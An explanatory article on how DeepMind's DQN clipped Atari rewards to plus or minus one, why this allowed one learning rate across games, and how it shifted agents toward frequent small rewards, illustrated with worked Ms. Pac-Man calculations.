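# How clipping Atari rewards to plus or minus one changed what DQN agents did

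## What reward does DQN learn from, and what is it scored on?

DQN (deep Q-network) is a program that learns to play video games from the picture on the screen and changes in the score. The AI company DeepMind presented a first version in 2013 and the best-known one in 2015. The 2015 version learned 49 Atari 2600 games, with a new network for each game but the same training settings for all of them. During training, DeepMind's researchers replaced every gain in score, whatever its size, with +1 and every loss with -1, which is called reward clipping. They then evaluated the trained agent on the ordinary game score, which was not exactly what it had learned to increase.

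### The Atari test suite

The Atari 2600, released in the late 1970s, was one of the first widely popular home consoles. Enthusiasts later wrote emulators, programs that run its games on an ordinary computer. Marc Bellemare and colleagues built a test suite on one of these emulators, Stella, and described it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The suite turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and must learn from experience which actions bring more reward. *CALE* (2024), a paper on a later extension of the suite, gives the makers' three reasons for choosing Atari games: the games vary a good deal, they pose the kinds of difficulties that agents may meet in practical settings, and their designers made them for people to enjoy, not to favour a research method.

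Atari games are also convenient because most are short and show the player a score, which can serve as a reward without further work, according to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), though someone has to program the suite to read each game's score from the console's memory. Newer consoles moved away from score-based play.

An agent in the suite has up to 18 joystick actions to choose from, and the emulator produces 60 screens, or frames, per second of play. DQN chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action until the next choice. Each choice is called an agent step, so there are 15 steps per second of play. At each step the network receives only the last four frames, shrunk and converted to greyscale. It is not given the rules, a list of objects or their positions. After the action, the emulator returns a new screen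 and the change in the game score, which is the raw reward. The raw reward is zero in most steps of most games.

### What the network learns to predict

An agent that cared only for the next reward would play badly, because many useful moves pay off later. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the return, the sum of future rewards in which each reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first DQN paper, write the return from step $t$ to the end of the game at step $T$ as

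$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. DQN's discount factor is 0.99 per agent step. That looks close to 1, but with 15 steps a second it bites fairly quickly: a reward ten seconds away counts for about 22% of its size, and one half a minute away for about 1%.

The Q-value of an action is the network's estimate of the return that will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The network has one output for each available action, so a single pass gives all the Q-values. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except on a small share of steps, when it acts at random to explore. Mnih and colleagues plotted this estimate over a short stretch of the submarine game Seaquest. It jumped when an enemy appeared at the edge of the screen, peaked as the agent's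 torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly its old level once the enemy was gone.

Nobody gives the network correct Q-values to copy. DQN builds its own training target out of the reward it has just received and its own estimate for the screen that came next:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions $a'$ available there. If the game has just ended, the target is the reward alone. The formula is based on the idea that an action's value should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that can follow. If the network's Q-values do not fit this relation, at least one of them is wrong.

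The difference between the target and the present estimate, $y - Q(s,a)$, is the prediction error. Each update changes the network's weights so as to reduce it. In its simplest form, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, set out, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

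where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ gives the direction in which to move them to raise the estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. In the experiments of that paper, which followed the settings of 2015, it was 0.00025 for every game.

Two other parts of DQN keep this process stable. The program stores its last million steps and trains on random samples from them, so that it isn't learning from a run of similar screens. The 2015 version also computes the second term of the target with an older copy of the network, which it updates only every 10,000 steps. Neither part changes the agent's goal. The reward $r$ is the only term in the target that comes from the game's scoring, and DeepMind changed that term.

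### The clipping rule

The rule goes back to the 2013 paper, which covered seven games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Scores differ greatly in scale between these games, and Mnih and colleagues wanted one learning rate to serve them all. They set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to -1, and left rewards of 0 as they were. DeepMind kept the rule when it went from seven games to 49. In symbols, with $r$ for the raw reward and $\tilde r$ for the clipped one:

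$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } r > 0 \\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{if } r = 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

Raw rewards of 10 and 1,600 both become 1, a loss of 100 points becomes -1, and a step in which the score does not change still yields 0. Some papers describe the rule as clipping rewards to the range from -1 to 1, while others, such as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), describe it as keeping only the sign of the reward. The two rules would treat a reward of 0.5 differently, but they give the same result here because Atari scores change in whole points.

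Almost every agent for the suite, including DQN, adjusted the rewards in some form. Some earlier ones divided each reward by the size of the first non-zero reward they met in the game. This keeps the proportions within a game, so a ghost worth twenty pellets is still worth twenty pellets after the division. The sign rule loses these proportions, and Mnih and colleagues warned in 2013 that this might affect performance, since the agent could not tell rewards of different sizes apart.

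Suppose, with invented Q-values, that the agent in Ms. Pac-Man eats a pellet. Its estimate for this action was 5.5, and its best estimate for the next screen is 5.2. The clipped reward is 1, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5.2 = 6.148. The prediction error is 0.648, and the update raises the estimate slightly. If the agent had instead eaten a ghost worth 1,600 points and reached a screen with the same best estimate, the target would still be 6.148, because that reward is also clipped to 1.

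DQN also uses error clipping, which is easy to confuse with reward clipping. Error clipping limits the prediction error used in each update to the range from -1 to 1. This restricts how far one surprising result can move the network, but it does not change the reward, and an agent could use either technique without the other.

### Points in Ms. Pac-Man

Ms. Pac-Man is the usual example in discussions of clipping because its rewards cover a wide range. The player steers through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. A power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and while they are blue the player can eat them for points that double with each ghost in the chain. The point values below come from Arcade History's *Ms. Pac-Man [Model CX2675]*, a catalogue entry for the Atari 2600 cartridge.

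| Event | Raw reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pellet | 10 | 1 |
| Power pellet | 50 | 1 |
| First ghost | 200 | 1 |
| Second ghost | 400 | 1 |
| Third ghost | 800 | 1 |
| Fourth ghost | 1,600 | 1 |
| Cherry (lowest fruit bonus) | 100 | 1 |
| Banana (highest fruit bonus) | 5,000 | 1 |

Eating a full chain of four ghosts earns 3,000 points, the same as 300 pellets. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018), DeepMind's own account, gives the same 10 points for a pellet and 200 to 1,600 for a ghost. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced a substitute for clipping called Pop-Art. One passage in it gives 25 points for a pellet and "at least 100" for a ghost, although its introduction gives up to 1,600 for a ghost. The slip doesn't affect the paper's argument.

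Clipping changes nothing in Pong. A player wins or loses one point at a time, so every raw reward is already -1, 0 or 1.

### How DeepMind scored the trained agent

Clipping applied only during training. In testing, the agent played the unmodified game, and its score was the undiscounted sum of all raw rewards from the start of play to the end, so a point in the fifth minute counted as much as a point in the first.

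In 2015 DeepMind had each trained agent play its game 30 times, for up to five minutes per play, and averaged the scores. Five minutes is 18,000 frames, or 4,500 decisions. An Atari game always starts the same way and reacts the same way to the same moves, so an agent might in principle do well by repeating one memorised sequence. To make this harder, DeepMind began each play with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, and had the agent take a random action 5% of the time.

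Raw scores cannot be compared between games. In the 2013 tests random play averaged about -20 in Pong and 354 in Beam Rider, which mostly reflects how the two games count. DeepMind therefore placed each result on a scale between random play and a professional human games tester:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

All three quantities are raw scores in the same game. Random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. For Ms. Pac-Man, the tables in the Double Q-learning paper give 307.3 points for random play, 15,693.4 for the human and 2,311.0 for DQN, so DQN scores 2,003.7 / 15,386.1, or 13.02%. Clipping may not explain all of this shortfall, because Double DQN, which that paper introduced to reduce overestimated Q-values, used the same clipped rewards and reached 3,210 points, or 18.87%.

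An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative score on this scale, as Double DQN did, slightly, in the game Gravitar. Where the human tester barely beat random play, the denominator is small and the percentages can be very large. In Video Pinball, the human scored 17,297.6 and random play 16,256.9, so DQN's 42,684 points work out at more than 2,500%. A few games like this raise the average a lot. Over the 49 games, DQN's mean was 241.1% and its median was 93.5%, so the median is the safer guide to how DQN did on a typical game.

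Scores also depend on the test conditions, which changed from paper to paper. When other researchers at DeepMind started DQN from positions in a human expert's games and allowed up to 30 minutes of play, its median fell to 47.5%. The Pop-Art experiments kept the idle starts but also allowed 30 minutes, across 100 plays, with random actions only 1% of the time. A longer limit gives an agent that survives more time to collect points, so raw scores from those experiments are not directly comparable with those from 2015, even for the same game.

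In the Double DQN experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues tested the agent after every million steps of a 50-million-step run and kept the best version. If those interim tests used the raw score, as the final ones did, the raw score affected which version of the network went into the results table. But it played no part in any update, so an agent could not learn from it that a ghost was worth more than a pellet.

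## Why were all rewards clipped to plus or minus one?

DeepMind clipped rewards so that it could use the same learning rate for every game. Mnih and colleagues argued in 2013 that clipping helps because it limits the size of the error derivatives, which determine how far each update moves the network's weights. They knew that clipping also hid the difference between large and small rewards, but they did not report a run without it, so readers in 2013 could not check how much clipping helped.

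### One learning rate for 49 games

DeepMind's 2013 agent used the same settings in all seven games, except that in Space Invaders it chose an action on every third frame instead of every fourth. The lasers in that game blink at a rate that made them invisible when the agent saw only every fourth frame.

The 2015 paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, reports that the team chose the settings by searching informally on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), because a systematic search would have taken too much computing. The team then used the same values for all 49 games, including Ms. Pac-Man, which was not one of the five.

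The learning rate therefore had to work in 44 games that nobody had tuned it on. Across the 57 games now in common use, the highest possible score ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Some games also give a reward at nearly every step, while others give none until the agent has learned something complicated.

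### How larger rewards lead to larger updates

The lower layers of DQN's network turn the screen into a list of features, $h$. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For one action:

$$Q(s,a) = w^\top h(s;\theta) + b$$

Here $w$ and $b$ belong to the last layer and $\theta$ stands for the weights below it. Write $\delta$ for the prediction error, $y - Q(s,a)$, and $J$ for the derivatives of the features with respect to $\theta$. Plain gradient descent then makes these two changes:

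$$\Delta w = \alpha\,\delta\,h \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta = \alpha\,\delta\,J^\top w$$

If every reward in a game doubles, the correct Q-values double, and so do the typical errors during training. The last layer's update is proportional to the error, so it doubles too. That is appropriate, because with the same features the last layer needs weights twice as large. The lower layers' update is proportional to the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, $w$. Both have doubled, so the update quadruples. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who make this argument in the Pop-Art paper, saw no good reason for the lower layers to depend on the scale of the rewards, since the last layer already accounts for it.

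A new network has small last-layer weights $w$ whatever the game, so at first the updates to the lower layers grow only in proportion to the rewards. As $w$ grows to match the targets, the updates come to scale with the square of the rewards.

The table uses Pong's rewards of 1 as the baseline and shows what would happen in a game whose rewards were all larger by the same factor. The largest factor is 1,600, the number of points for a fourth ghost in Ms. Pac-Man.

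| All rewards, relative to Pong | Last layer's update | Lower layers' update |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 (a pellet) | 10 | 100 |
| 1,600 (a fourth ghost) | 1,600 | 2,560,000 |

Ms. Pac-Man mixes small and large rewards, so the last row overstates the usual difference from Pong. But the mixture causes another problem. If the last layer's weights have grown to fit the pellet rewards, they are about ten times as large as in Pong. When the agent then unexpectedly eats a fourth ghost, the error is about 1,600, and the lower layers receive an update 16,000 times the size of Pong's. Neural networks respond very unevenly to changes in their weights, so one such update can make the predictions much worse. With a learning rate small enough to prevent this, the agent would learn very little from pellets.

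A separate learning rate for each game wouldn't fully solve this either. In the last row of the table, the learning rate would have to be 2.56 million times smaller to keep the lower layers' updates the same size as in Pong. The last layer would then move in steps 1,600 times smaller than in Pong, even though its weights need to be 1,600 times larger.

Changing the scale of the rewards also differs from changing the learning rate because it moves the targets. If an estimate is 5 and its target is 4, doubling the learning rate doubles the downward step. Doubling the rewards instead raises the target to 8, so the same estimate has to rise. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *ANS*, made this point about the networks that estimate values, and tested it on simulated robots. Their agents learned the task well with some reward scales and learned nothing with others. Larger scales generally did better,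 and one agent failed to reach a good solution when its rewards were halved. The tasks and algorithms were different from DQN's, but the result is a reason to doubt that smaller rewards are always safer, or that there is anything special about 1, which DeepMind picked for convenience before looking for a learning rate that suited it.

### What RMSProp corrects

DQN did not use plain gradient descent. It used RMSProp, an optimiser that keeps a running average of the square of each weight's recent gradients and divides the next gradient by the root of that average:

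$$\Delta\theta_i = \alpha\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{v_i + \varepsilon}}$$

In this simplified form, $g_i$ is the update direction for one weight, $v_i$ is the running average of $g_i^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient in a game is a million times larger, the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor and the step stays the same, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. RMSProp therefore removes much of the difference between games with uniformly small rewards and games with uniformly large ones, so the factors in the table above do not carry over directly to DQN.

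RMSProp also evens out the size of updates in the last layer, where they should grow with the targets. If the last layer's weights must become 1,600 times larger but each step stays the same size, training takes far more steps to reach them. Van Hasselt and colleagues contrasted RMSProp with a method that rescales updates only in the lower layers, leaving the last layer free to adapt to the size of the targets.

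RMSProp also works less well when rewards are both rare and large. Suppose the running average gives 5% of its weight to the newest squared gradient, pellets produce gradients of 1, and a ghost then produces a gradient of 160. The average jumps to about 1,281 and its root is about 36, so the ghost's step is about 4.5 times the ordinary one, which is tolerable. But the average stays high afterwards, so the next pellet's step is only one thirty-fifth of its usual size, and pellet steps take nearly 120 more updates to return to half their usual size. DQN averages each update over 32 stored transitions, which softens the effect.

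An experiment in the Pop-Art paper gives some evidence that this matters. The researchers trained a small network to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but showed it 65,535 on every thousandth example. Plain gradient descent did best with a learning rate of about 0.0003, a tenth of the best rate for the versions that normalised their targets, and its error hardly fell between the large examples. RMSProp gave very similar results.

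Later evidence is more favourable to optimisers of this type. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, trained a more recent DeepMind agent on raw rewards and found that rescaling its errors made no meaningful difference to its overall performance. They attributed this mainly to Adam, an optimiser that also scales its updates using a running average of squared gradients. Their agent already had a design and settings that worked well on Atari, so the result doesn't show that the DQN of 2015 could have managed without clipping, but it suggests that the case for clipping depended partly on the tools of the time.

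### A ceiling of 100 on the return

Clipping also puts a firm limit on the Q-values that the network has to learn. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

and the smallest is -100. An agent would reach the ceiling only by gaining points on every single step without end. If it gains points on every tenth step, the return is about 10 on average, and if it gains them on every thousandth step the average is about 0.1. The network's estimates can overshoot these limits while they are wrong, but the values it is trying to learn cannot.

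The 2015 paper's plots of DQN training on Space Invaders and Seaquest fit this arithmetic. The average score per game reaches thousands of points, while the average Q-value over a fixed set of screens stays near 10 or below. The score is the total of all points in a game, whereas the Q-value is based on the number of scoring events, mostly those in the next several seconds.

With raw rewards, the limit on returns would differ from game to game. It would still be 100 in Pong, but it would be 160,000 in a game that could award 1,600 points on every step. An agent can't score that much on every step of Ms. Pac-Man, so its actual returns would be far lower, but they could easily reach the thousands when it is close to a chain of blue ghosts.

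The limit on returns also depends on the discount factor, and would be 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.999. When Schaul and colleagues trained the same network to predict returns with several discount factors, from 0 to 1, the training losses typically differed by a factor of about 100. Clipping kept DQN's returns within the same range across games only because DeepMind also used the same discount factor in every game.

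### Gradients measured on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how much clipping evened out gradient sizes across games. They trained Double DQN with the usual clipping, without it, and with Pop-Art instead. During training they recorded the norm (overall length) of the gradient and took the median for each game. The table shows how widely these medians spread over the central 95% of the 57 games, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

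| Version of Double DQN | Spread of gradient norms |
|---|---|
| Raw rewards, no clipping | More than six orders of magnitude |
| Clipped rewards and errors | Almost four |
| Pop-Art | Less than two (roughly 1 to 20) |

Without clipping, the largest gradients were more than a million times the smallest. The researchers concluded that no single learning rate could suit this range, because updates would be far too small in some games or far too large in others. This can severely hurt performance. When DeepMind (2018) trained one network on all 57 games with raw rewards and no normalisation, its median human-normalised score stayed near zero.

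Clipping reduced the spread in gradient sizes by a factor of more than 100, which supports the reasons Mnih and colleagues had given three years earlier. But the largest gradients were still several thousand times the smallest. The most likely explanation is that clipping makes rewards the same size without making them equally frequent. In the example above, a game that gives a reward of 1 on every tenth step has a return of 10, while a game that gives the same reward on every thousandth step has a return of 0.1.

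The measurements have two limits. The version trained on raw rewards also lacked error clipping, so the drop from six orders of magnitude to four is the combined effect of reward and error clipping, and the measurements don't show how much came from reward clipping alone. The gradient norms were also taken before the optimiser rescaled the gradients, so the actual steps probably differed less between games than the norms did.

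Schaul and colleagues found similar variation between games with their newer agent. On raw rewards, its average training loss was below 0.01 in a handful of games and above 10,000 in another handful, and the losses in two games could differ by ten orders of magnitude. This kind of loss grows with the square of the error, so the errors themselves could differ by about five orders of magnitude. The loss in a single game could also rise or fall a great deal as the agent improved, so even a learning rate chosen for one game might not suit it throughout training.

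### Why error clipping alone would not have been enough

Error clipping also restricts the updates, so it might seem to make reward clipping unnecessary. But it acts only after the agent has worked out its prediction error from whatever rewards it receives:

$$\bar\delta = \max\bigl(-1,\ \min(1,\ \delta)\bigr)$$

The 2013 paper describes training on the plain squared error and doesn't mention clipping it. DeepMind added error clipping in the 2015 version and reported that it made learning more stable. Accounts of DQN sometimes conflate error clipping with reward clipping. For instance, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives stable training as the reason for clipping rewards, which is closer to what the 2015 paper said about clipping errors.

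With raw rewards, error clipping would make large Q-values very slow to learn. A simple example shows this by replacing the network with a table that holds one number for each situation. Each update moves that number towards a fixed target by a tenth of the error. The number of updates needed to get from 0 to within 1% of the target is as follows.

| Target | Without error clipping | With error clipping |
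|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | 44 | 112 |
| 3,000 | 44 | 29,700 |

Without error clipping, a larger target produces larger steps, so an estimate reaches a large target as quickly as a small one. With it, the estimate has to climb to 3,000, the value of a full chain of ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, in steps of at most 0.1. These numbers would not apply exactly to a real network, because RMSProp rescales its steps and one update changes the estimates for many screens. But the limit would still slow the last layer, where large targets require large changes. It would limit updates to the lower layers less, because those updates would still grow with the last layer's weights.

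Error clipping would also distort what the network learns about uncertain rewards. Imagine that a move wins 1,600 points three times in ten and nothing otherwise, and leave later rewards aside. The correct estimate is the average, 480. With clipped errors, each success pushes the estimate up by at most one unit of error, the same as a success worth 10 points would. The upward and downward pushes balance when

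$$0.3 \times 1 = 0.7 \times Q$$

which gives a Q-value of about 0.43. The update has stopped tracking the average and comes close to tracking the median, the middle outcome, which is zero here.

If the 1,600-point reward is clipped to 1 first, the correct average is 0.3. All the errors then lie between -1 and 1, so error clipping doesn't change them and the estimate settles at 0.3. Reward clipping thus keeps most errors in the range where error clipping does no harm. The agent accurately learns the average clipped reward, though not the average number of points.

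### Why not divide by a constant?

A less drastic remedy would be to divide all the rewards in a game by one number, as some agents before DQN did. This keeps the rewards in proportion, so an agent that increased the divided rewards would also increase the raw ones, but the number is difficult to choose.

Dividing rewards by 1,600 in Ms. Pac-Man would reduce the fourth ghost to 1 and a pellet to 0.00625, leaving a beginner that eats only pellets with almost nothing to learn from. Dividing by 10 would suit the pellets but leave ghosts worth up to 160 and the banana worth 500. Earlier agents divided by the first reward of the game, which in Ms. Pac-Man would usually also mean dividing by 10. In a game where the first reward is exceptionally large, that method would shrink all the later rewards.

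Someone who knows a game can choose a sensible scaling constant by hand, but the program then needs a separate setting for each game, which DeepMind wanted to avoid. The alternative is to estimate the scale from play. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) describes an agent that did not clip rewards and instead used sampled games to estimate the average Q-value and the scale of the rewards, so that it could learn normalised values. Such samples are most reliable when early play resembles later play. For example, an agent that has not yet learned to chase ghosts will underestimate how large the rewards can get.

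It is also not obvious which statistic to use. Schaul and colleagues considered several simple candidates and found cases where each one fails. For example, dividing rewards by their standard deviation ignores any constant amount that the agent gains or loses at every step. In Skiing, the agent receives a large negative reward on each step, and these rewards add up to very large negative returns even where they barely vary. A running estimate also has to include a first large reward before the network learns from it, or the resulting update can be enormous.

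Even scaling rewards by a well-chosen constant would not handle every event. The score counter in Asterix has six digits and returns to zero at 1,000,000, so an agent that reaches that score receives a raw reward of about minus one million in a single step. Any constant that suited the game's ordinary rewards would leave this one huge, whereas clipping reduces it to -1.

Clipping doesn't require an estimate of a game's reward scale, so it works from the first reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues objected that it still relies on knowledge of Atari, where most nonzero rewards lie outside the range from -1 to 1. In a task that gave rewards of 0.01 for one success and 0.5 for another, clipping would change neither reward, and the difference in scale would remain.

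## What does an agent with clipped rewards maximise?

An agent with clipped rewards learns to maximise a return that adds up +1s and -1s instead of points. Some ways of playing therefore earn a high return but a low game score.

### The clipped return

With the clipped reward $\tilde r$ in place of the raw one, the formula for the return splits into two sums:

$$\tilde R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\tilde r_{t'} = \sum_{t' \in G} \gamma^{\,t'-t} \;-\; \sum_{t' \in L} \gamma^{\,t'-t}$$

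Here $G$ is the set of steps, from $t$ onwards, on which the score rises, and $L$ is the set on which it falls. All other steps contribute 0. The clipped return is therefore the discounted number of steps that gain points minus the discounted number that lose points. The size of each gain or loss doesn't appear in the formula.

Van Hasselt and colleagues write in the Pop-Art paper that clipping leads the agent to optimise the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) adds the condition that all nonzero rewards must be larger than 1. This condition fits Ms. Pac-Man, where no event takes points away. In games with penalties, the agent also has to limit the number of steps on which it loses points.

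A clipped agent is indifferent to the size of a reward, but it does not avoid large ones. If a ghost and a pellet are equally close and lead to equally good positions, their Q-values should be equal. *DQN 3.0*, the program DeepMind released with the 2015 paper, picks at random when the highest Q-values are exactly equal. A network's estimates will rarely be exactly equal, so small errors would usually determine the choice. If the ghost is one step closer, the agent should take the ghost.

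An agent trained on clipped rewards should pass up a large reward only if pursuing it takes extra time, means missing smaller rewards, or might fail. Suppose it can either eat a pellet for certain or, in the same time, chase a fourth ghost that it would catch nine times in ten. In raw points, the chase is worth 1,440 on average and the pellet 10. After clipping, the chase is worth 0.9 and the pellet 1, so the agent should eat the pellet. An agent trained on raw rewards should chase the ghost whenever the chance of catching it is above 1 in 160.

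Clipped rewards define the goal of training, but a trained network only approximates the best Q-values. An agent may therefore also miss ghosts because it is bad at catching them. We can only tell how closely it follows the incentives by observing its play.

### Two routes through the maze

Suppose that an agent in Ms. Pac-Man has to choose between two routes, and that nothing else happens on either of them. On Route A it eats a pellet on each of steps 1 to 10. On Route B it eats four ghosts, worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points, on steps 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first step is undiscounted, so a reward on step 10 has the weight $0.99^9$. The clipped returns are:

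$$\text{A:}\quad 1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{9} = \frac{1 - 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 9.56$$

$$\text{B:}\quad 0.99^{9} + 0.99^{19} + 0.99^{29} + 0.99^{39} \approx 3.16$$

The raw return for each route is the sum of each reward's weight times its points. Every pellet is worth 10 points, so Route A's raw return is 95.6. On Route B, the ghosts contribute about 183, 330, 598 and 1,081, which add up to 2,192.

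| Measure | Route A (ten pellets) | Route B (four ghosts) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Points on the scoreboard | 100 | 3,000 |
| Raw return | 95.6 | 2,192 |
| Clipped return | 9.56 | 3.16 |

Route B is worth about 23 times as much as Route A in raw rewards, but only a third as much in clipped rewards. Discounting contributes little to this reversal, since the clipped totals without it would be 10 for Route A and 4 for Route B. Route A would still be worth more with only four pellets (3.94). With three pellets (2.97), the clipped agent should go after the ghosts.

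The example treats the routes as alternatives, but an agent could eat the ghosts first and the pellets afterwards, on steps 41 to 50, because pellets stay in place until eaten. Its clipped return would then be 3.16 + 0.99⁴⁰ × 9.56, or 9.559. If it ate the pellets first and the ghosts stopped being edible in the meantime, its clipped return would be 9.562. These returns are almost equal, although eating the ghosts as well earns 3,000 more points. The agent that skipped the ghosts would also be free to score elsewhere 40 steps earlier, which could easily give it the higher clipped return.

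### How long a reward is worth waiting for

Without clipping, a large reward can make up for a long delay. A fourth ghost $n$ steps away is worth as much as a pellet now when

$$1600 \times 0.99^{n} = 10, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 160}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 505$$

The ghost outweighs the pellet until it is 505 steps away, or about 34 seconds at 15 steps per second. Doubling a reward adds 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds, to this limit, so the 5,000-point banana would outweigh the pellet until it was about 618 steps away.

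With clipped rewards, the immediate pellet is worth 1 and the ghost, $n$ steps away, is worth $0.99^n$, so any delay makes the ghost worth less than the pellet. Even a banana on the next step is worth only 0.99, so if the agent could have only the banana or the pellet, it should take the pellet.

An agent more often has to decide whether to interrupt what it is doing. Suppose that its present course has a clipped return of 10, which it would get from eating a pellet on about every tenth step. It could instead make a detour of $d$ steps, collect one reward on the last of them, and then carry on as before. The detour is worth making if

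$$0.99^{\,d-1} + 10 \times 0.99^{\,d} > 10$$

An agent with clipped rewards should therefore make a detour of at most nine steps, or 0.6 seconds, for a reward of any size. In raw points, the current course has a return of 100, so an agent with raw rewards should detour for up to 282 steps, or almost 19 seconds, to reach a fourth ghost. That agent should detour for at most nine steps to reach a single pellet, so clipping gives every reward the same limit as a pellet.

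The longest worthwhile detour gets shorter as the agent scores more often, because a detour then delays more rewards. If the agent's current course has a clipped return of 20, the limit is four steps. An agent that gets better at eating pellets therefore has less reason to go out of its way for a ghost.

### Small gains and large losses

Clipping treats penalties in the same way. A course of action that brings three gains of 10 points and one loss of 1,000 is good in clipped rewards and bad in raw ones:

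$$\text{clipped: } 1 + 1 + 1 - 1 = +2 \qquad\qquad \text{raw: } 10 + 10 + 10 - 1000 = -970$$

These totals are undiscounted. If the four events fall on consecutive steps, with the loss last, the discounted totals are about +2.00 with clipping and -941 without it, so the conclusion is the same.

An agent that maximises clipped rewards can favour a large net loss of points over doing nothing. If it gains 10 points now and loses 1,000 on the next step, then with a discount factor of 0.99 its raw return is -980, but its clipped return is 1 - 0.99, or +0.01. This is slightly better than the return of 0 for doing nothing, although errors in the network's estimates could easily hide such a small difference.

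Clipping should also make an agent refuse some good trades. If the agent has to lose 10 points three times to win 1,000 at once, the raw total is +970, but the clipped total is -2 because the win counts no more than any one of the losses.

### When the best policy stays the same

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Clipping leaves the best policy unchanged if all nonzero rewards in a game have the same size, $c$. Every raw reward is then $c$ times the clipped one, and the same goes for the returns:

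$$r_t = c\,\tilde r_t \quad\text{at every step, so}\quad R_t = c\,\tilde R_t$$

If all nonzero rewards in a game have the same size, clipping divides every return by that size. This doesn't change the order of the returns, so the policy with the highest clipped return also has the highest raw return. In Pong, the rewards are already plus or minus one, so clipping leaves them unchanged. In a game where every target was worth 100 points and nothing carried a penalty, clipping would divide the returns by 100.

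Clipping does no harm if all rewards are the same size. It also does no harm if the sizes differ but the agent never has to choose between large and small rewards, for example if the large ones lie on the way to the small ones.

The values that DQN learned in Pong are easy to interpret for this reason. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* plots them during a single rally. While the ball was travelling towards the agent's side, the values of all actions were around 0.7. The value of moving down soon fell to -0.9, because the agent would have missed the ball and lost a point, while the value of moving up stayed high. The values then rose until the agent was about to win the point.

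The same researchers also plotted the agent's value estimates in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 when it was about to break through the wall, and above 23 when the ball had got behind the wall and could knock out many bricks quickly. Each step on which a brick disappears adds 1 to the clipped return before discounting, however many points the brick is worth. A steady return of 23 corresponds to scoring on about every fourth step, so the rise to 23 reflects a higher expected rate of scoring.

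The equal-size condition only ensures that the clipped and raw *returns* agree on the best policy. DeepMind judged its agents on the raw score, which has no discounting. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that an undiscounted score differs from the objective most agents are trained on, and recommends that papers state the discount factors for both training and evaluation. Removing clipping would not remove this difference. A fourth ghost 600 steps away has a discounted value of only 3.8 raw points, so even an unclipped agent should prefer a pellet now, although the ghost would add 160 times as much to the score.

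Hessel and colleagues also treat clipping and discounting as related choices, because researchers use both to replace the true objective with one that is easier to learn. Whether this works in a given game depends on how good a proxy the easier objective is for the true one.

### Several rewards in one agent step

The formula counts steps, so it matters how the program treats two scores in the same step. DQN repeats each action for four emulator frames, and the agent can score on any of them. The program could add up the points from the four frames and then clip the total, or clip each frame's points and then add up the results. The table compares the two orders.

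| Points on the four frames | Raw total | Sum, then clip | Clip, then sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10, 0, 10, 0 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 10, 0, 0, -10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 0, -1,000 | -980 | -1 | 1 |

The released code, *DQN 3.0*, appears to sum rewards across skipped frames before clipping. The learning program receives one reward for each agent step and clips it to the chosen range. The loop that tests the agent receives the same kind of reward and adds it, unclipped, to the current game's score. These test scores would be too low if the rewards left out points from skipped frames, so each reward almost certainly covers all four frames. *Revisiting the ALE* likewise describes the reward as the difference in score between the previous time step and the current one. Common wrappers, the small programs that connect an agent to the emulator, also add up the rewards from the four frames before passing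 on the total.

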